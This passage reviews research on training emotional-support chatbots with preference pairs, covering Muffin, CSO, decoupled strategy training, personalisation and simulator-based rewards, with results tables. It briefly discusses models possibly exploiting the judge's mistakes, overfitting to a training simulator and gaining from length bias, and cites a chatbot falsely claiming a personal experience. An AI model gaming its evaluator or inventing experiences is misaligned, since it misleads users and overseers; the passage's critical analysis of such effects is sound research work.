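| BlenderBot | 64.83 | 71.26 | +6.43 | 64.51 | 73.78 | +9.27 |
| BlenderBot-Joint | 61.48 | 64.76 | +3.28 | 63.30 | 66.54 | +3.24 |
| TransESC | 63.24 | 66.02 | +2.78 | 41.21 | 41.43 | +0.22 |
| KEMI | 70.90 | 72.33 | +1.43 | 66.23 | 66.47 | +0.24 |
| MultiESC | 70.00 | 72.38 | +2.38 | 60.83 | 60.87 | +0.04 |

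All five chatbots improved modestly when generating one reply per prompt, and the paper reports these results as statistically significant. Unhelpful replies fell by nearly a fifth for BlenderBot and about a twentieth for KEMI, but more than a quarter of each chatbot's replies were still unhelpful after training. The before-and-after comparisons are more reliable than comparisons between chatbots, because the data was prepared differently for each chatbot and TransESC also used a different split between training and test sets.

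Results were less favourable on the ten-reply test, where TransESC, KEMI and MultiESC gained 0.24 points or less, so the mix of helpful and unhelpful candidates hardly changed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which makes helpful replies more probable than unhelpful ones but does little to eliminate the unhelpful ones. Suppose a chatbot has six helpful candidates and four unhelpful ones, and the most probable one is unhelpful. If training moves a helpful candidate to the top, the user gets a better reply, but still only six of the ten candidates are helpful.

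This explanation fits Muffin's small margin, since the loss for a pair reaches zero as soon as the helpful reply is slightly ahead. It also means that a user who asked one of these three chatbots for another answer would still be quite likely to get an unhelpful one. But the explanation doesn't fit the two BlenderBots. The plain version improved more on ten replies than on one, and the Joint version improved about equally on both, so training did change their candidates. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

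TransESC's coherence score was 74.76% with one reply but only 43.93% with ten. Wang and colleagues suggest that the background knowledge TransESC generates for itself may be noisy. That could explain why its coherence was the lowest of the five, but not the drop, since the noise should affect both tests. A more likely reason for the drop is that diverse beam search made TransESC produce replies it would rarely give in normal use. If so, much of its training went into ranking replies that users would rarely have seen.

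### Similarity to the human supporter's reply

Wang and colleagues also measured how closely each reply resembled the one the human supporter had written. BLEU counts the short word sequences that two texts share, and BLEU-2 uses sequences of up to two words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. CIDEr gives less weight to common phrases, so, as Cheng and colleagues explain, it gives higher scores to replies with details specific to the person's situation.

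| Starting model | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 7.02 → 7.58 | 16.09 → 16.26 | 14.95 → 13.90 |
| BlenderBot-Joint | 7.54 → 8.38 | 17.72 → 18.35 | 17.38 → 19.12 |
| TransESC | 7.10 → 7.17 | 17.47 → 17.54 | 22.07 → 22.72 |
| KEMI | 8.15 → 8.31 | 17.17 → 17.30 | 15.09 → 15.45 |
| MultiESC | 9.19 → 9.28 | 20.92 → 21.26 | 28.84 → 31.26 |

Across eight such measures and five chatbots, 37 of the 40 scores rose, mostly by a little. The only statistically significant fall was in BlenderBot's CIDEr score. Its BLEU and ROUGE-L scores rose, so its replies seem to have become closer to the human supporters' in ordinary wording but not in the details. Wang and colleagues noticed that, before Muffin's training, BlenderBot often said it could understand or had experienced something similar. Such phrases seldom fail any of the three criteria, and the training may have made them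 more common. That would explain why BlenderBot became less specific while also making the largest gain in the judge's assessment, although the paper doesn't test this.

Supporters in ESConv often talk about their own experiences. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) points out that they are trained peers, and that peers often do this although professional counselling norms discourage it. Muffin's judge also accepts such remarks from a chatbot. One person complained that an older friend still treated her like a child. After Muffin's training, BlenderBot-Joint answered that it had once had a slightly older friend and had been through the same thing. The reply passed all three criteria, even though a chatbot cannot have had this experience.

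Similarity scores are weak evidence of helpfulness, because there are many good ways to comfort someone and the human supporter used only one. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) found that many common automatic measures do not correlate strongly with human judgements of dialogue. In Liu and colleagues' results, for example, BlenderBot-Joint had a slightly lower BLEU-2 score than plain BlenderBot, 5.35 against 5.45, yet people who chatted with both preferred the Joint version's support by 51 to 34. Muffin's scores do show that its training did not make the chatbots write less like human supporters.

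### Training on one criterion at a time

To test whether all three criteria were necessary, Wang and colleagues retrained BlenderBot-Joint with labels from one criterion at a time. They compared these versions on similarity to the human replies, and did not report the judge's verdicts or human ratings for them.

| Criteria behind the labels | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
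| None (starting model) | 18.77 | 7.54 | 17.72 | 17.38 |
| Empathy | 19.58 | 8.06 | 18.46 | 19.61 |
| Skill | 18.68 | 7.51 | 17.98 | 17.84 |
| Coherence | 20.04 | 8.10 | 18.24 | 18.07 |
| All three | 20.59 | 8.38 | 18.35 | 19.12 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that training on any single criterion improves on the starting model and that training on all three works better than training on any one. Both claims are slightly too strong, because training on skill alone lowered the two BLEU scores and training on empathy alone gave the best ROUGE-L and CIDEr scores. The experiment also measured only similarity, so it can't show that a chatbot needs to meet all three criteria to be helpful.

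A plausible cause of the weak result for skill is that few replies failed on it, which left few pairs for Muffin's contrastive loss, since the loss uses only pairs in which one reply passes and the other fails. Among BlenderBot-Joint's ten replies per prompt, 90.56% passed on skill, against 79.31% on empathy and 79.75% on coherence. Wang and colleagues write that skill had the lowest percentage of replies that were not unhelpful, but in their results it had the highest. They probably meant that it had the lowest percentage of unhelpful replies.

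A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Ten replies form 45 pairs. If each reply fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected number of mixed pairs is

$$45\times 2p(1-p).$$

With the failure rates above, this gives about 7.7 mixed pairs per prompt for skill, 14.8 for empathy and 14.5 for coherence. The true numbers are probably lower, because replies to the same prompt tend to pass or fail together, but skill clearly has the fewest bad examples. Combining the criteria gives about 20.9 mixed pairs per prompt, so the combined labels may have done better partly because they supplied more training pairs, not only because they covered more kinds of fault.

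The number of mixed pairs does not explain why some chatbots improved more than others. By the same formula, all five had between 20 and 22 pairs per prompt, but their gains with one reply ranged from 1.43 to 6.43 points.

The imitation term in Muffin's loss, which trains the chatbots further on human replies, is unlikely to account for most of the full method's gain in similarity scores. The version trained on skill had the same term, and its scores hardly moved, though the contrast on skill may have cancelled out the term's effect.

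### What human raters preferred

Wang and colleagues chose BlenderBot-Joint, KEMI and MultiESC for the human comparison. They drew 100 instances for each model and showed four raters the conversation so far, then the model's replies from before and after Muffin's training, in random order. The raters imagined themselves as the person seeking help and picked the better reply, or a tie, on five questions. The last question was which reply was more helpful overall.

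| Starting model | Muffin's reply more helpful | Tie | Original reply more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot-Joint | 41% | 46% | 13% |
| MultiESC | 31% | 51% | 18% |
| KEMI | 24% | 64% | 12% |

Muffin's replies won more often than they lost in all three cases. On how well they comforted the person, they won at least twice as often as they lost. Fluency hardly differed, with ties in 81% to 91% of instances.

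The evidence is strongest for BlenderBot-Joint. A sign test, which ignores ties and measures how likely chance alone is to produce a split at least this uneven, gives a p-value below 0.001 for that chatbot, but about 0.07 for KEMI and 0.09 for MultiESC. Those two results are suggestive at best on their own, though all three are in the same direction. A reply could also win with only two of the four raters preferring it, if the other two saw no difference. This rule treats both sides alike, so it shouldn't favour Muffin.

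The raters' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.39. Wang and colleagues call this relatively high for a subjective task, where values between 0.2 and 0.6 are typical. Later emotional-support studies reported higher agreement, with 0.54 among three annotators in *ESC-Skills* and 0.68 among three annotators with doctoral-level expertise in psychology in *CARE* (2025). The comparison with *CARE* is a little unfair, because its system beat its rivals by wide margins, and people agree more easily when one reply is much better than the other.

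None of the raters was seeking help, and they spent about 40 seconds on each pair of replies. They saw only a single turn, so their votes can't show whether a whole conversation would have left anyone feeling better.

### The same judge for training and grading

The judge's pass rates have a more basic weakness than the human ratings because the same judge labelled the training replies. A chatbot could therefore raise its pass rate by learning the judge's mistakes. In an earlier check, the judge disagreed with a human annotator on 12% of the replies, which is more than any of the one-reply gains.

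One of the paper's examples shows that a passing reply can differ little from a failing one. A man whose girlfriend had left said he had been a burden to her and would be one to any woman he met. At first, KEMI praised his attitude, called him strong and predicted that he would find someone better. The judge failed this reply on skill. After Muffin's training, KEMI called him a very good person who would find someone much better, and the judge passed it. Leaving out the misplaced praise is an improvement, but the new reply still doesn't address what he said about being a burden.

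The human ratings partly address this worry, because the raters did not see the judge's labels and still preferred Muffin's replies. The chatbots also rank in the same order on both measures, which would be hard to explain if Muffin had merely taught them to exploit the judge. BlenderBot-Joint improved most according to the judge and had the largest lead in the human comparison, followed by MultiESC and then KEMI, although the human results for the last two were nearly equal.

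But the ratings are only relative, so they can't confirm the percentages themselves. They also leave out TransESC and plain BlenderBot. BlenderBot is the more important omission, because it had the largest gain with the judge and the fall in CIDEr, which makes it the most likely of the five to have learned safe, generic replies. There is also some reason to doubt the judge's results for it. Before Muffin's training, the judge passed plain BlenderBot more often than the Joint version, while the people in Liu and colleagues' study preferred the Joint version. Those people rated whole conversations, though, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other.

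Wang and colleagues also tested the judge's feedback on GPT-3.5, without training the model. When the judge failed a reply, they told GPT-3.5 what was wrong and asked for a revision, up to twice. The share of replies passing all three criteria rose from 75.57% to 88.27% after one round and 93.65% after two. Some rise was almost guaranteed, because GPT-3.5 kept revising a failed reply until the same judge passed it or the attempts ran out. The human ratings are more informative. On 50 instances where the original and revised replies differed, four raters found the revised reply more helpful in 62% and the original in 8%. Only 20% to 30% of all replies differed, so revision clearly improved perhaps one reply in six. The experiment shows that the judge's criticisms can be useful, but it is not evidence for the contrastive loss, which was not used.

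### Missing comparisons

The main experiments compare each chatbot only with its own earlier version. They include no RLHF or DPO baseline, although DPO was already available and could have used the same ten replies. The results therefore support Muffin as an improvement over leaving these chatbots unchanged, but give no reason to prefer its loss to the alternatives. The experiments also lack a simpler baseline, in which each chatbot is fine-tuned only on its own replies that passed. This would have shown how much of the gain depended on contrasting those replies with the ones that failed.

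## Later emotional-support models trained on preference pairs

The emotional-support systems of 2025 mostly start from general language models with seven to nine billion parameters, roughly 50 to 100 times as many as the chatbots Muffin improved. These models seldom lose track of a conversation. More typically, they tend to overuse a few support strategies, whatever the user needs. The available strategies include asking a question, reflecting a feeling, offering reassurance and giving advice. Kang and colleagues measured this problem in 2024 and called it preference bias. "Strategy bias" is clearer here, because "preference" already has another meaning in this kind of training.

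Their measure compares the model's strategy with the one in a reference reply. Each mismatch counts as a win for the model's choice over the reference's, and a Bradley-Terry model turns these wins into a preference value for every strategy, averaging about one. The bias score is the standard deviation of these values, so it is zero when all strategies have the same value. *DecoupledESC* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a sample of 500 replies from ESConv in which human supporters asked a question 110 times and offered reassurance 85 times. The model chose a question 135 times and reassurance 50 times, which gave preference values of 1.41 and 0.55.

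### Searching a tree of conversations

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, attribute this bias partly to imitation training. A model that sees only one good reply per turn doesn't learn why another strategy would have been wrong. Their method, CSO, collects worse alternatives for each turn and uses DPO to train the model to prefer the good reply.

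They began with 100 conversations from ExTES, a collection that a language model had written, and expanded them by Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. Each branch of the tree is a possible next turn that uses one of eight strategies. GPT-4o-mini played the seeker and the supporter, rated the strategies and judged the replies. The search repeats four steps:

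1. From the opening message, follow the branches with the highest value of
$$Q + P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{parent}}}}{N+1}.$$
Here $Q$ is the branch's average reward so far, $P$ is GPT-4o-mini's rating of the strategy, and $N$ counts earlier visits. The second term favours promising branches that the search has seldom tried.
2. At the end of that path, rate the eight strategies and write a reply and the seeker's answer to it.
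3. Continue the conversation for several turns, always with the top-rated strategy, while the judge scores each supporter reply.
4. Average those scores and update $Q$ for every branch on the path.

A branch's value therefore depends on the replies that follow it as well as on its own. The judge gives each reply up to four points for empathy ($E$), information ($I$), resemblance to a human ($H$) and strategy ($S$), and the reward is

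$$R = \frac{E+I+H+7S}{10}-3.$$

Strategy carries 70% of the weight. A reply with three points for strategy and full marks on everything else gets 0.3, below the cut-off of 0.5 for a good branch. A reply with no points for empathy and full marks on everything else gets 0.6 and passes, although it would have failed under Muffin's rule. Such replies should be rare, because the judge's instructions for scoring strategy also mention empathy.

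Zhao and colleagues took complete conversations in which every supporter turn was above the cut-off and paired each of those turns with branches below the cut-off that answered the same message. This produced 3,113 preferred and 8,157 rejected replies. Human evaluators who checked 100 pairs favoured the preferred reply's strategy in 61% of comparisons and the rejected reply's in 15%. For empathy, the figures were 46% and 33%, so the labels are a much better guide to strategy than to empathy. The preferred replies were also about a quarter longer, so DPO may have trained the model to favour length too.

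The table compares CSO with imitation of good replies from the same tree. Macro F1 measures how well the model's strategies match the reference strategies, with all eight strategies weighted equally.

| Starting model | Weights trained | F1: before | F1: imitation | F1: CSO | Bias: before | Bias: imitation | Bias: CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | all | 29.79 | 30.28 | 33.11 | 1.18 | 2.65 | 1.11 |
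| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 29.79 | 31.25 | 34.51 | 1.18 | 2.65 | 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | all | 19.84 | 21.73 | 28.78 | 2.47 | 2.34 | 1.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 19.84 | 21.54 | 23.16 | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | all | 31.31 | 32.52 | 35.61 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.54 |
| Gemma-2-9B | LoRA | 31.31 | 31.40 | 35.77 | 1.33 | 1.55 | 1.23 |

CSO improved accuracy for all three models. It also reduced bias in five of the six cases, but bias rose in the fully trained Gemma. Three crowdworkers compared replies on 100 samples and found CSO's more satisfactory than the imitation model's in 62% of cases and less satisfactory in 19%.

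Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the search was necessary by replacing the low-scoring branches with replies that used a randomly chosen strategy. With LoRA, this cut Gemma's F1 from 35.77 to 29.86, slightly below where it started, and Llama's from 34.51 to 31.79. Qwen's hardly changed, so carefully chosen bad examples seem to matter for some models but not all. Replacing DPO with KTO, a loss that uses single replies labelled good or bad instead of pairs, improved both of the fully trained Gemma's scores, raising F1 to 39.73 and cutting bias to 0.81.

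An F1 of 35 may understate how well a model chooses strategies, because the reference strategy may not be the only suitable one and some replies need several. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026), three professional annotators ranked 50 simulated conversations per system and placed two systems that could combine strategies within a reply above one that could not. Extra reasoning and reinforcement learning also contributed to this result.

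### Training strategy and wording separately

In CSO, a single preference label covers both the strategy and its wording. Suppose the burned-out student needs a question, and the rejected reply is "Why can't you just study like everyone else?" This reply uses the right strategy with terrible wording. Zhang and colleagues argue that rejecting the whole reply also teaches the model to avoid questions. Conversely, a kind and well-written reply may be rejected only because it used the wrong strategy.

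The DPO formula suggests a slightly different diagnosis. If the model first names a strategy $s$ and then writes the reply $y$, the log-probability of its output splits into two parts:

$$\log\pi(s,y\mid x)=\log\pi(s\mid x)+\log\pi(y\mid x,s).$$

When both replies in a pair use the same strategy, the strategy's part is identical for both and cancels out of the margin. The pair then has no direct effect on the choice of strategy and can harm it only through weights that the two tasks share. When the strategies differ, the margin contains both parts, and training can lower the loss by changing either one. The wording has far more tokens than the strategy's name, so much of the change may go into the wording even when the strategy was the problem.

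An experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits either account. They trained models on pairs in which both replies used a good strategy and differed only in wording, and on pairs in which the rejected reply had both a bad strategy and bad wording. Training on the second kind left the models less biased.

To address this, they trained two modules, a planner that chooses the strategy and a generator that writes a reply to match. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on ESConv and collected the models' mistakes. The judge was a language model whose prompt contained examples of psychological errors labelled by three professional psychologists. The planner's 21,370 preference pairs contrasted the human supporter's strategy with a mismatched one. The generator's 11,887 pairs contrasted human replies with model replies that followed the same strategy but lacked empathy, shifted the emotion too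 early or sounded like a template. They then trained each module on its own pairs with DPO.

| Starting model | Training | Bias | Strategy F1 | Empathy (of 5) | Helpfulness (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | joint, imitation | 0.31 | 20.27 | 2.29 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | joint, DPO | 0.30 | 18.97 | 2.36 | 2.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | separate, imitation | 0.27 | 21.37 | 2.40 | 2.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | separate, DPO | 0.22 | 21.77 | 2.54 | 2.02 |
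| Llama-3.1-8B | joint, imitation | 0.26 | 19.97 | 2.22 | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | joint, DPO | 0.28 | 19.89 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | separate, imitation | 0.23 | 21.36 | 2.39 | 1.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | separate, DPO | 0.15 | 22.94 | 2.64 | 2.17 |

Separate training with DPO gave the lowest bias, the best strategy accuracy and the highest empathy scores for both models. GPT-4.1 mini, which scored empathy and helpfulness, rated joint DPO as more helpful in both cases. However, three licensed psychologists compared 100 samples from the two Llama versions and preferred separate training on all four of their criteria, including helpfulness, with kappas between 0.43 and 0.62. The experts' view deserves more weight, but the conflict shows how much a result can depend on the judge. Even after separate training, at most 27% of replies were free of errors, only about seven percentage points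 more than after ordinary imitation.

Imitation had already removed most of the bias. Before any training, joint Qwen had a bias of 2.17 and joint Llama had a bias of 1.03. Fine-tuning on ESConv reduced these to 0.31 and 0.26. But in the CSO experiments, imitation more than doubled Llama's bias, most likely because the data were different. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on human conversations from one collection, whereas Zhao and colleagues' imitation data came from a search that started with only 100 conversations. So imitation doesn't always make a model rigid, and bias scores from the two studies aren't comparable.

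### Revising generic replies to fit the user

A model can choose a suitable strategy and still give everyone similar answers. In *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support*, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2025) note that models trained by imitation rely on stock openings such as "It sounds like..." and "I'm sorry to hear that...". They also object that methods like Muffin, which apply the same criteria to everybody, overlook differences in what users find helpful.

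The framework trains a model on its own revisions. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B on ESConv. Each model then replied to messages from two synthetic collections, summarised what the conversation revealed about the user's personality, situation and emotions, and revised its reply using that summary. The revision became the chosen reply and the original became the rejected one. After training on these pairs, each model repeated the process with its new replies. The aim is for the final model to write a personalised reply without first summarising and revising.

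The method filters out some poor data but otherwise treats the revised reply as better than the original, without a separate judge to compare them. The loss is the sum of DPO and an equally weighted imitation term on the revised reply. Because this term applies to the preferred reply, it protects that reply's probability more directly than Muffin's imitation term does.

After two rounds, Llama's BLEU-2 had risen from 18.38 to 20.06, Qwen's from 19.18 to 20.02 and Mistral's from 19.44 to 20.25. ROUGE-L fell for all three, but both metrics are weak measures of personalisation. The human evaluation is more relevant, though it covered only Llama. Fifty undergraduates each held and rated conversations of at least eight turns, and the versions trained on preference pairs improved on every quality, most noticeably engagement, helpfulness and informativeness. Four graduate students also chose between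 two models' replies at every turn of longer conversations, and they preferred both of these versions to the one trained only by imitation. Ye and colleagues did not calculate agreement between the raters.

This answers the objection only in part. The revised replies take more account of what the user has said, and people who talked to the model preferred them. But the students' ratings were averages, which can't show whether each person got the kind of help they wanted. No one checked the personality traits the model inferred against the users' own accounts, either. A stronger test would show two people with the same problem both of their replies and see whether each preferred the one written for them. Ye and colleagues have shown that replies can become less generic, which may please nearly everyone, whatever their personality.

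### Rewards from later turns

Several groups now score what happens after a reply, because a reply can look excellent on its own and still lead to no progress. *ESCRAG-R1* (2026), however, still rewards each reply separately, using a reward model trained on preference data.

Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, also used preference pairs but chose the preferred reply based on the seeker's later messages. At each turn, Llama-3-8B had two candidate replies, and GPT-4o-mini, playing the seeker, continued the conversation from each. The preferred reply was the one after which the seeker expressed certain personal values, such as self-direction, more often over the next three turns. Kim and colleagues did not simply reward positive emotion because a sentiment classifier scored a polite "Thank you" higher than a message in which the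 seeker admitted difficulties but committed to change.

DPO on 3,301 such pairs reduced the intensity of seekers' negative emotions at the end of the conversation, as estimated by GPT-4o-mini, from 1.86 to 1.75 on a five-point scale. The correlation between GPT-4o-mini's estimates and real seekers' ratings in ESConv was only 0.345, so a difference of 0.11 means little. Two clinical psychologists, both co-authors, praised the model for acknowledging people's difficulties and pointing out their strengths, but wanted it to understand each person's circumstances more deeply.

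*Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AFlow, which builds on CSO's tree search. AFlow treats the total reward at the ends of the tree as a quantity that flows back towards the start. In the ideal solution, a strategy's probability equals its share of the reward reachable from that point. If asking a question leads to endings worth 6 in total and giving advice leads to endings worth 2, the model should ask a question 75% of the time. The model therefore still uses weaker but useful strategies some of the time, whereas DPO would keep widening the gap between them and the preferred ones. AFlow also uses a hinge loss like Muffin's to train an evaluation model to rank the better strategy higher.

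With Qwen2.5-7B, AFlow reached a strategy F1 of 63.58 on conversations expanded from ESConv, and removing the flow constraint lowered this to 55.07. Human experts preferred AFlow's replies in 48.5% of comparisons with GPT-4o and GPT-4o's in 16.3%, but GPT-4o was an old model by 2026. The main comparison omits CSO, AFlow's predecessor, so the size of the improvement over CSO is unknown. AFlow's rewards come from a judge's ratings of the supporter's replies, not from any change in the user.

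Other systems do reward changes in a simulated user, using reinforcement learning instead of fixed pairs. In *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a language model played someone with a hidden intention and an emotion score from 0 to 100. The final score was the reward for the whole conversation. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark of such conversations, but DeepSeek-V3 normally played the user in both training and testing.

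A single final score doesn't show which replies helped, so *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds credit for each turn, based on how much the simulated user's distress falls and trust rises. If the credits for three replies are 0.04, −0.02 and 0.01, subtracting their average of 0.01 leaves 0.03, −0.03 and 0, and multiplying by 15 gives adjustments of 0.45, −0.45 and 0. If the whole conversation earned a training signal of 0.5, the three replies would receive 0.95, 0.05 and 0.5. Because the adjustments sum to zero, they redistribute credit among the replies while keeping the average signal at 0.5.

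On a scale from −100 to 100, where zero means no change in the user, this raised Qwen3-8B from −22.4 to +22.4. Using the final score alone raised it only to −4.9. The trained model would have ranked second among the 15 untrained models in the study, just behind Claude Sonnet 4.6. But when DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced the simulator used in training, the trained model's score dropped to +16.6, which would have put it tenth. The model had evidently learned something general, but also some behaviour that suited its training simulator in particular. Both simulators were also biased towards their own models. However, human judgements broadly supported the rankings of the untrained models, with a correlation of 0.82 for the main simulator.

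The same study found a weakness that would not show up in ordinary comforting conversations. When the models had to hold a boundary under pressure, all 15 untrained models left users worse off, and the trained Qwen3-8B produced almost no net benefit (+0.2).

Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, return to the question of personalised help. Their simulated users need both emotional relief and help with thinking a problem through, and each user has a different curve for how receptive they are to guidance at a given level of agitation. The method, NeMo, measures both kinds of improvement two turns after a reply and weights them by the user's current needs:

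$$\tilde r = w_{\text{emo}}\,\Delta_{\text{emo}} + w_{\text{cog}}\,\Delta_{\text{cog}}, \qquad w_{\text{emo}}+w_{\text{cog}}=1.$$

A reply that raises the emotion score by 10 points and the thinking score by 2 receives a reward of 8.4 if the user is distressed and has an emotional weight of 0.8, but only 3.6 if the user is ready for guidance and has an emotional weight of 0.2. If one score rises and the other falls, the method weights the two changes equally. Bo and colleagues intend this to stop progress on one score from making up for harm to the other, but a gain of 10 and a loss of 4 still produce a reward of 3.

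NeMo raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on the two outcome scores from 58.91 to 79.09, while RLVER scored 66.88. A version of NeMo with fixed equal weights reached 74.51, so most of the lead over RLVER came from parts of the method other than the weighting. On simulated users with a different range of curves, NeMo's lead shrank from 12.2 points to 3.5. Four human annotators compared complete conversations and preferred NeMo's to RLVER's on most qualities.

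NeMo comes closer than Ye and colleagues' framework to a standard of helpfulness that varies between users, because it can give the same reply different rewards. But the users' needs follow from a psychological theory built into the simulator, which also produces the main outcome scores. Whether the weights match what real people want at a given moment remains untested.

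## Counselling replies rated on seven principles

NeMo scores a reply by what happens to a simulated user afterwards. PsyCoPref, a set of preference pairs that first appeared in 2025, uses a simpler test, in which a judge model reads single replies to a counselling client and rates them. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2026), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, started with 26,483 client messages and collected four replies to each from a pool of 20 language models. GPT-4o then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles:

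- empathy and emotional understanding
- relevance to the particular client
- clarity and conciseness
- avoidance of harmful language or content
- encouragement of self-exploration
- support for the client's autonomy and confidence
- sensitivity to how ready the client is to change

A reply's score is the unweighted average of its seven ratings. Two replies to the same message become a preference pair only if their scores differ by at least 1. This threshold removes pairs that are hard to rank, but it also loses finer distinctions between replies.

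The last three principles are specific to counselling. An ordinary assistant should usually answer a request for directions directly, but a counsellor who immediately tells a client what to do has often made a mistake. Some evidence suggests that such specialised criteria work better than general ones. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) surveyed 335 people with experience of mental-health problems about what they wanted from a therapist. They turned the answers into personas, and a judge model compared replies from the viewpoint of 50 of them. A model trained on five counselling criteria plus safety won 74.1% of its comparisons on overall preference, compared with 56.9% for one trained on safety plus Grice's maxims, which are general rules for good conversation. The test probably favours the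 counselling criteria somewhat, because the survey asked people how much they valued those same qualities.

### How an average can hide a dangerous reply

Suppose a client writes that their antidepressant makes them feel numb and they want to stop taking it. Reply A is warm, clear and closely fitted to the client, but encourages them to stop that day, which can be dangerous. It gets 1 for avoiding harm and 5 for everything else. Reply B is a little flat and suggests speaking to the prescriber first. It gets 5 for avoiding harm and 3 for everything else. The averages are

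$$\frac{6\times5+1}{7}\approx4.43 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{6\times3+5}{7}\approx3.29.$$

The gap is 1.14, so the pair enters the training data with the dangerous reply marked as chosen. Under a rule like Muffin's, where a single failure makes a reply unhelpful, A would fail and B would pass, which would reverse the label.

Another problem with the threshold is that it excludes any pair of replies that differ only in safety. Two replies' total scores must differ by at least seven points for their averages to differ by 1, but a single principle can contribute at most four. If one reply gets 5 for avoiding harm, the other gets 1, and their other scores are equal, their averages differ by only 0.57. In practice, GPT-4o would probably mark a dangerous reply down on other principles too.

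Under the one-failure rule, a single mistake by the judge can reject a faultless reply, and this becomes more likely as criteria are added. At the 5% error rate on each criterion used as an example for Muffin, the share of faultless replies that pass would drop from 86% with three criteria to 70% with seven. Averaging seven ratings reduces the effect of the judge's mistakes, because independent errors partly cancel out. It is the better choice when the ratings are noisy and no fault is much worse than another. For counselling, it seems more sensible to reject any seriously harmful reply and judge the others by their average rating.

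In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) had 100 mental-health professionals rate answers to questions from a public counselling forum. Llama 3.3 had the highest overall rating of the three models, 4.29 out of 5, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each had about 3.3. But the professionals also flagged 14% of Llama's answers for giving medical or therapeutic advice that only a licensed professional should give, about twice the rate for the other two. The overall ratings alone would not have shown this problem, which the study recorded only because the rating form had a separate yes-or-no question about it.

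Beikzadeh and colleagues also measured how training that focuses on another quality affects safety. The table gives each model's average win rate against all the others in the comparison, on 600 test questions.

| Training | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, empathy only | 20.9% | 44.8% |
| DPO, empathy only | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| DPO, joint loss for empathy and safety | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| MODPO, empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |

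MODPO is a version of DPO that adjusts the margin for each pair to take account of a second criterion. It gave up 16 points on empathy compared with DPO on empathy alone, but gained about 15 on safety. (These are relative figures, so a safety score of 47.8% doesn't mean that half the replies were unsafe.)

When Beikzadeh and colleagues trained MODPO on four or five counselling criteria plus safety, its safety advantage almost disappeared. The version trained on empathy and safety had beaten the untrained model on safety by 69.8% to 29.7%. The versions with more criteria averaged safety win rates of about 52% to 54%, against 46.8% for the untrained model, a difference that was not statistically significant. They attribute this to the training signal being spread over more objectives. PsyCoPref combines its criteria differently, but giving safety one seventh of the score carries a similar risk.

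### What longer replies contributed

Zhang, Eack and Chen used the pairs to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and compared its replies with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also judged the replies. The second column of results shows an estimate of how often it would have preferred the Llama model's reply if both replies had been the same length.

| Version of the 8B model | Win rate against GPT-4o | With length controlled |
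|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| After DPO | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| After iterative DPO | 87.0% | 77.0% |

After ordinary DPO, the model appeared to beat GPT-4o easily, but the two tied once length was controlled for. DPO still raised the length-controlled win rate by 30.8 points, about 70% of the 43.6-point gain without the control. After iterative DPO, the model was well ahead of GPT-4o with or without the control.

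Win rates get harder to raise as they approach 100%, so odds are a fairer measure of how much length mattered at each stage. Before training, the odds of winning without length correction were about 1.8 times the odds with it. The ratio rose to 2.8 after DPO and fell to 2.0 after iterative DPO. The first round of training therefore seems to have made the model benefit more from length, while the later rounds mostly improved other things. Iterative DPO added almost 28 points to the win rate with length controlled, compared with 14 without the correction.

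However, the correction removes a real advantage of some longer replies along with the judge's bias toward length, so the corrected figures aren't simply the true ones. A reply that acknowledges a feeling, shows an understanding of the situation and asks a good question needs more words than one that only acknowledges the feeling. But PsyCoPref's principles also include conciseness, so a model that wins partly by writing more is going against one of them.

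### Offline and online pairs

The original pairs are offline because the replies came from a fixed pool of models. Iterative DPO adds online pairs. The model being trained writes new replies to client messages, and a reward model trained on PsyCoPref scores them to form pairs for another round of DPO. Using the reward model costs less than having GPT-4o give seven ratings to every new reply.

Online training did better than training on offline pairs alone, which improved performance at first and then reduced it. This is probably because the offline pairs stay the same while the model changes. They correct the model's actual faults early on, but later they mostly lower the probability of replies it would no longer write anyway. With online pairs, the reward model scores the model's current replies, so it can penalize faults that have only just appeared.

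This may also explain why length mattered less after iterative DPO. In a pool of 20 models, the stronger ones may well write longer replies, so offline pairs can teach a model that longer is better. Replies from one model are likely to be closer in length.

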